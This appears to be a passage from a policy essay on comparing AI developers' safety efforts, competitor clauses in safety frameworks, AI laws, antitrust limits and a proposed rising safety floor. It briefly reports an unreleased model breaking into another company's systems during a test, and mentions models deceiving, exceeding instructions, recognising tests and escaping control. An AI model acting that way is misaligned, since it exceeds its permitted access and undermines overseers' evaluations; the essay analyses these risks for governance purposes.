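A harder problem is that much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it more useful. Training a model to reliably follow instructions, for example, makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want and easier to sell. Suppose a company devotes 6 of its 100 units of research compute to pure safety work, 80 to pure capability work, and 14 to work that serves both. Its safety share is 6 percent if it counts the shared work as capability research, 13 percent if it splits that work evenly, and 20 percent if it counts it all as safety.

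Dean and Larsen would count as capability research anything that improves capabilities at all, which gives 6 percent for safety. This makes sense for their purpose, because a developer that had promised to slow down could otherwise relabel its capability research as safety. But 6 percent is too low as a measure of safety effort, and the rule would penalise a company whose safety research turned out to be commercially useful. For a safety benchmark, it would be better to publish the 14 units of shared work as a separate, unallocated item. Regulators can divide a utility's shared head office costs fairly accurately in proportion to staff numbers or turnover, but nobody has a comparable rule for dividing the benefits of a training run.

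Shared work also complicates any rule that sets a minimum share for safety. In Gan's simulations, a developer loses little by committing to a share before it knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also advances capabilities. A minimum share would give developers a reason to favour this kind of research, since it meets the requirement and also improves the product.

An audit can reduce misreporting, but not enough to support fine comparisons between developers. Dean and Larsen think a developer determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, and that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the possible error is larger than the entire 4 percent that goes to other research in their example. Auditors could then tell whether a developer had moved half its compute away from capability research, but not whether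 it did twice as much safety research as a rival.

### What a regulator could compare now

| Item | Comparable in late 2026? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, whistleblower policies and published test results | Yes | They show what a company has written down, not what it does |
| Resistance to attempts at misuse, on a common test | Yes, among models with similar capabilities and private weights | Testers need equal access and time |
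| Models' tendency to deceive or exceed their instructions | Only roughly | Models may recognise the test |
| Serious incidents | No | They are rare, and companies define and report them differently |
| Outside testing, in working days and queries | Soon, if developers report it | No common form for reporting |
| Safety staff | Soon, with a common definition | Most companies publish no number |
| Compute for safety | Not yet | Shared work, different denominators and unaudited figures |
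| Total cost of safety, including delay | No | Nobody can observe what the company would otherwise have done |

A regulator could find out at fairly low cost how close developers' compute figures are to being comparable. It could write descriptions of 30 typical research projects and ask each developer to sort them into safety, capability and shared work. If five developers put nearly all the projects in the same categories, their published shares would be worth comparing once someone had audited them. If one developer classified 10 of the projects as safety and another classified 20, the definitions would need more work before anyone compared the companies' spending.

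## Writing AI safety rules that refer to competitors

Frontier AI developers already compare themselves with one another when they decide how much protection a model needs. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, examined the thirteen safety frameworks that companies and research labs had published by October 2025. At least six of them included competitors' models in the assessment of a model's risk: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*).

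These companies look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. Marginal risk is easier to estimate than total risk, and using it resembles the French GAMAB rule that a new tram must be no more dangerous than existing ones. But when the baseline is a competitor's model, a developer may be able to weaken its own safeguards because the competitor's are weaker. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

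### What the developers wrote

Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

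OpenAI added a similar clause with more conditions in April 2025. Before making a change, it must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released or developed a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

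Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but the new version still allows weaker security for a model if public models with weaker security are at least as capable. The new version also describes some safeguards as effective for society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection".

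Meta's definition of critical risk includes a comparison with other models. A model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this definition means that once one developer has released a model that makes an attack possible, a second model with the same abilities doesn't count as critical.

OpenAI's clause may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into another company's systems during a test. In late September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

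### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy in February. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On novel biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, that developers should make a strong argument that even well-funded teams could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting that standard alone.

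An appendix adds three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads in developing a "highly capable" model | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
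| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The second commitment applies only if *every* relevant competitor is careful, so it becomes less likely to apply as the number of competitors grows. If each competitor independently has an 80 percent chance of being able to make the required argument, the chance that the commitment applies is 64 percent with two competitors, 41 percent with four, and 17 percent with eight. A cost benchmark, by contrast, becomes more reliable with more comparators.

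The first two commitments also cover only very advanced models. The policy links "highly capable" to AI that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress. METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but that estimate was for well-specified tasks, not the overall capabilities that the threshold refers to.

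None of the three commitments covers a competitor that has an equally advanced model and weak safeguards. Anthropic states that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but does not promise to. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else released one first. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, replies that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That is true, but Anthropic used to need an exception to go ahead with inadequate safeguards, and now it has a firm duty to delay only in particular situations.

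The third commitment is the closest to yardstick competition, because it compares Anthropic with the best competitor and takes cost into account. OpenAI's monitoring is a possible test case. According to Constantin, it samples every token, or fragment of text, that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, for about 20 percent more compute. If this were significantly better than Anthropic's own monitoring and would cost Anthropic no more, Anthropic would have to try to match it. But Anthropic itself judges whether both conditions are met, with limited information about OpenAI's systems.

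### Why a developer might not want to be careful alone

The companies argue that a safeguard achieves little if anyone can avoid it by using a rival's model. Suppose 1,000 people want help with a cyberattack, and they all know of a model that will provide it. If a second developer with an equally capable model refuses to help them, it prevents no attacks but still loses money, speed and customers.

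Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose the chance to study the most advanced models and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

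GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. But it also warns that other companies may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### GovAI's reply

Williams and colleagues divide the companies' reasoning into three steps. The developer must establish that a rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival has weaker safeguards, and that weakening the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

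The first step is hard because developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. To assess a rival's model, Anthropic may have to rely on published test results that are incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods. The second step is no easier because companies keep some safeguards secret and outsiders can't always infer them from how a model behaves.

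Even fairly accurate assessments can produce many false alarms when the situation they are meant to detect is rare. Suppose a developer assesses rivals' models 100 times, and in 10 cases the rival has an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. If each assessment is right 90 percent of the time, the developer will find 9 of those 10 cases but also raise 9 false alarms among the other 90. Half of the findings that would justify lowering its safeguards will then be mistaken. A developer under commercial pressure may also be more willing to believe such findings.

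The third step depends on the type of harm. For misuse, total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by combining the two models. If 300 of the 1,000 attackers above know about only the more famous model, its safeguards still matter for those 300.

The number of accidents depends on how many people use each model. Suppose a model without a certain safeguard seriously harms one user in a million each year, and the safeguard prevents 90 percent of those cases. A small developer with 10 million users and no safeguard harms 10 of them a year. A larger developer with 100 million users and the safeguard also harms 10. If the larger developer drops the safeguard to match the smaller one, the yearly total rises from 20 to 110.

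The argument for matching a rival is weakest for loss of control, where the AI system itself causes the harm. If one poorly controlled model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, two independent ones have a combined chance of nearly 2 percent, and five have 4.9 percent. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might interact and make one another more dangerous.

The companies' argument is therefore strongest when the risk is misuse and an equally capable model is already free to download, because nobody can withdraw that model and attackers can easily find it. The argument does not justify a general right to match whatever a competitor does.

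### How the least careful firm sets the level

Cost regulators usually take their benchmark from average or above-average firms. A competitor clause can tie the standard to the worst firm and let the developer that benefits choose which rival to compare itself with. Suppose five developers' safeguards block 99, 98, 97, 95 and 80 percent of harmful requests. If the first four weaken theirs to 81 percent, each still blocks more than the fifth. If all five receive the same number of harmful requests, the share that gets through rises from 6.2 to 19.2 percent. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would not prevent this, though its other conditions might.

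Standards can also slip gradually. If each decision raises total risk by 5 percent, a developer may reasonably call the increase small, but ten such decisions raise the risk by 63 percent. Nobody would notice unless someone tracked the total.

A competitor clause might also fail to protect a developer in court. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all of them liable. A developer that dropped a safeguard it had used would also struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the risk.

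### Comparison in AI law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Its Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. The code's main test is absolute in form, since a developer must decide in advance what risk is acceptable and keep the model within that limit whatever competitors do, although developers write the criteria for acceptable risk themselves.

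Under the code, a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model can avoid some requirements, including outside evaluation. The developer has to know the reference model's design and safeguards in detail, so it will usually have to use one of its own earlier models. The code also calls for "state of the art" methods, a relative standard that rises as the field improves. Its security commitment allows a comparison with models whose weights are public, but Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether developers may use competitors as a baseline for other safety risks.

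California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe how they use recognised standards and industry best practice, but the law sets no required level of safety. A developer whose framework allows it to match a rival's weaker safeguards could therefore probably do so without violating that framework. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate documents, so California may not be able to enforce the competitor commitments in Anthropic's main policy.

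New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned releasing models that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, an absolute standard like the one the judge applied to the tugs without radios. The version that legislators and the governor agreed on that December dropped the ban and followed California's approach more closely. It takes effect in January 2027.

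Congress had not passed any of the main federal proposals by early December 2026. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Law or bill | Main requirement | Relative or absolute? |
|---|---|---|
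| EU Code of Practice | Keep risk within the developer's own criteria, using state-of-the-art methods | Absolute test, with relative methods and exemptions |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Neither, unless the developer's framework contains such a standard |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Similar to California's | Neither; the abandoned ban was absolute |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Absolute only if the government blocks a model |
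| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Absolute, at a level the regulator would choose |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for some harms, possible limits on capability growth | Mainly absolute |

None of these laws and bills sets a developer's required level of safety directly from its competitors' average, as a yardstick would. But comparisons with competitors affect the methods these laws and bills call for and the exemptions they allow, and could affect what a regulator counts as dangerous.

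### Four ways to keep standards from falling

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also raise standards when a company leads by example. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". Amodei writes that recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and after a few such conversations, those companies become more interested in the practice. He says pressure also comes from customers and the media.

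The spread of safety frameworks gives this view some support, since Anthropic published the first in 2023 and twelve other organisations had followed by October 2025. But competitor clauses spread too. Anthropic widened its clause in October 2024, and the other five companies had published theirs by the following April. This order suggests that exceptions can spread as easily as safeguards, though it doesn't prove that the others copied Anthropic, because all of them faced the same commercial pressure. Setting an example is also likely to work better for practices that recruits can see than for secret ones, such as protection against theft.

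In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model until January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Rivals' decisions on whether to delay their own training will test the theory better than any praise they offer.

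A safety law removes a company's fear of being the only careful one, at least among the companies the law covers. Amodei wants laws to require testing and block the training or release of models whose safeguards have not kept pace with their capabilities. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports a suggestion that a federal centre could decide when a pause is warranted. Critics might reply that a company can support regulation and still write weak rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

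According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's leaders also propose that developers agree on capability limits, with safeguards required before each step up. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes setting those limits relative to people's abilities. Developers could not loosen such a standard by all performing badly, just as makers of driverless cars could not loosen a standard based on human drivers.

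OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct next word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10. Developers would have to use the same text and units. The score would show only when a model needs closer scrutiny, because predicting text well does not make a model safe. OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or what evidence would let a developer pass it (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

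**Rules could require a safety case from each developer.** A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and is already used in aviation and nuclear power. Safety cases suit developers that differ too much for a common checklist, and they work even if only one developer is left. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that engineers did not predict. Anthropic prefers arguments to fixed lists of controls, which it has found too rigid, but admits that developers may disagree widely about what a good argument is. A regulator would need experts who can reject a persuasive but wrong argument, as in the expert supervision planned for Dutch energy networks.

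*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) proposes that governments set safety goals and license private regulators to meet them. Each developer would have to hire one, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods of oversight. This could bring in expertise that governments lack. But a developer might choose the most lenient regulator, so the government would need to compare the regulators' results and withdraw licences from those that failed. Serious accidents are too rare to reveal quickly which regulator is worst. With only five developers, a regulator that lost one client might also lose most of its income.

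### Antitrust limits on cooperation

Developers could in principle prevent a race to the bottom by agreeing on minimum safeguards, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. An agreement to delay models limits what customers can buy, and a good motive may not be enough to make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

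On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that public support for an AI slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). A company may normally decide on its own to delay a model, and companies may jointly ask the government for regulation. It is less clear whether public statements such as "we will slow down if others do" can themselves create an agreement. Anthropic's commitments about competitors are similarly conditional, although Anthropic adopted them alone.

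Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The legal risk depends on what the companies share. Sharing safety costs, computing plans or release dates can help rivals coordinate prices and output, whereas sharing a method for blocking requests about weapons has little effect on either. Competitors often reduce the risk by having a third party publish only averages, but when there are few firms, each can infer a lot about the others from an average. If three developers use an average of 8 percent of their research compute for safety, one that uses 5 percent can work out that the other two average 9.5 percent. With only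 two developers, each can calculate the other's figure exactly.

American antitrust agencies once offered health care providers some protection for exchanging cost data if a third party collected the data, the figures were at least three months old, and at least five providers contributed, with none accounting for more than a quarter of any statistic. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023. Even under the guidance, a group of five AI developers of unequal size would probably have exceeded the one-quarter limit.

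A regulator could avoid most of this problem by collecting the data itself. If the law requires each company to report separately, the companies make no agreement with each other and don't need to see one another's figures. The regulator would also have to avoid passing sensitive data between them, for instance by publishing a requirement without the individual companies' costs used to set it.

Outside evaluators already working inside the companies could help check such reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, including METR, which has also studied Anthropic's internal data. An evaluator that works at both companies could apply the same definitions at each. But it should be legally required to report to the regulator, because a private evaluator that carried cost data between competitors could create the antitrust problem it was meant to solve.

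### One possible design

These points suggest a floor that can rise through comparison but never fall because of it. The following design is only an illustration, and no government has proposed it in this form:

1. The regulator sets an absolute floor for models above a certain level of capability. For example, outside testers with equal time and access may succeed in no more than 5 percent of their attempts to get help with a weapon.
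2. Any developer or independent researcher can present a safeguard that does better. The regulator tests it on models from at least two developers.
3. Every developer covered by the rule confidentially reports what the safeguard costs, or would cost, using common definitions.
4. If the safeguard works and is affordable, the regulator raises the floor for everyone after a notice period. It does not lower the floor if a competitor falls short, merges or leaves the market.

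Suppose one developer's new filter reduces the share of attempts that succeed from 5 to 2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement, the regulator would need about 590 independent attempts with each filter, old and new. That is feasible, whereas waiting for accidents would not be. But the attempts may not be independent, because an attacker who finds one successful trick can use it many times. Testers would therefore have to try many different methods rather than repeat a few prompts.

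Suppose the filter uses 3 percent of its inventor's compute, and three other companies report that it would use 4, 5 and 12 percent of theirs. The regulator should leave out the inventor's figure when deciding how much compute companies can spare, since a company could propose a safeguard that takes a much larger share of its rivals' compute than of its own. The remaining figures have a median of 5 percent. The regulator would then investigate the 12 percent figure, which could reflect an inefficient system, a smaller company or an attempt to block the rule.

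This design changes the incentive to share safeguards. Under a cost yardstick, an inventor loses when rivals copy its improvement and cut their costs, which is the problem Dalen identified. Under this design, rivals have to pay for the new safeguard too, so the inventor no longer bears a cost that they avoid. But a developer may still hide a good safeguard if revealing it would prevent the developer from dropping it later. All the developers could also agree to reveal nothing, so the regulator should accept proposals from independent researchers and do its own research.

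The promise never to lower the floor needs careful wording. If each increase has a 10 percent chance of requiring something useless, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten increases will do so. The floor should therefore fix the level of protection and leave the method open. A developer could replace the filter with anything that passed an equally demanding test, and the regulator could drop a measure that protected nobody. But the regulator could not let a developer take more risk because a competitor already had.

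### Who would object

Large developers would probably object to the cost reports. Even if the figures were confidential, a leak could reveal the developers' computing plans, and officials who had seen them might later work for a competitor. Developers could also complain, as TenneT did, that they could not check the evidence. An independent expert could check it for them, but the public would have to trust decisions based partly on secret figures.

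Smaller developers would object that some safeguards have large fixed costs. A monitoring team that costs $50 million a year adds 0.5 percent to a budget of $10 billion but 25 percent to one of $200 million. Letting small companies buy monitoring from a shared service would be better than exempting them, since they can release dangerous models too. Developers that publish their weights would face a harder problem, because users can remove a filter from a downloaded model. For the most dangerous capabilities, the floor might amount to a ban on publishing weights, which supporters of open models would strongly oppose.

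People worried about competition with China would object that a national floor slows domestic companies while foreign ones continue. Amodei thinks US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a safeguard that delays a model by months could use up much of that lead. The objection is weaker for safeguards that prevent accidents among a company's own users, because those work whatever happens abroad. The floor could also apply to foreign models sold in the country, though not to models that foreign companies use only in their own countries.

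Supporters of safety cases would argue that scoring developers on a test encourages them to prepare for it, and that models may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. They could accept the floor for misuse, where this matters less, but want a separate safety case for risks such as deception and loss of control.

The strongest objection is that AI is advancing too fast for such rules to keep up. The minimum standard rises only after someone has shown that a better safeguard works, so a new danger might arrive before anyone has a defence against it. To handle that case, the regulator would need the power to stop training or release until a developer had a defence, and would have to use that power even if every competitor had gone ahead.
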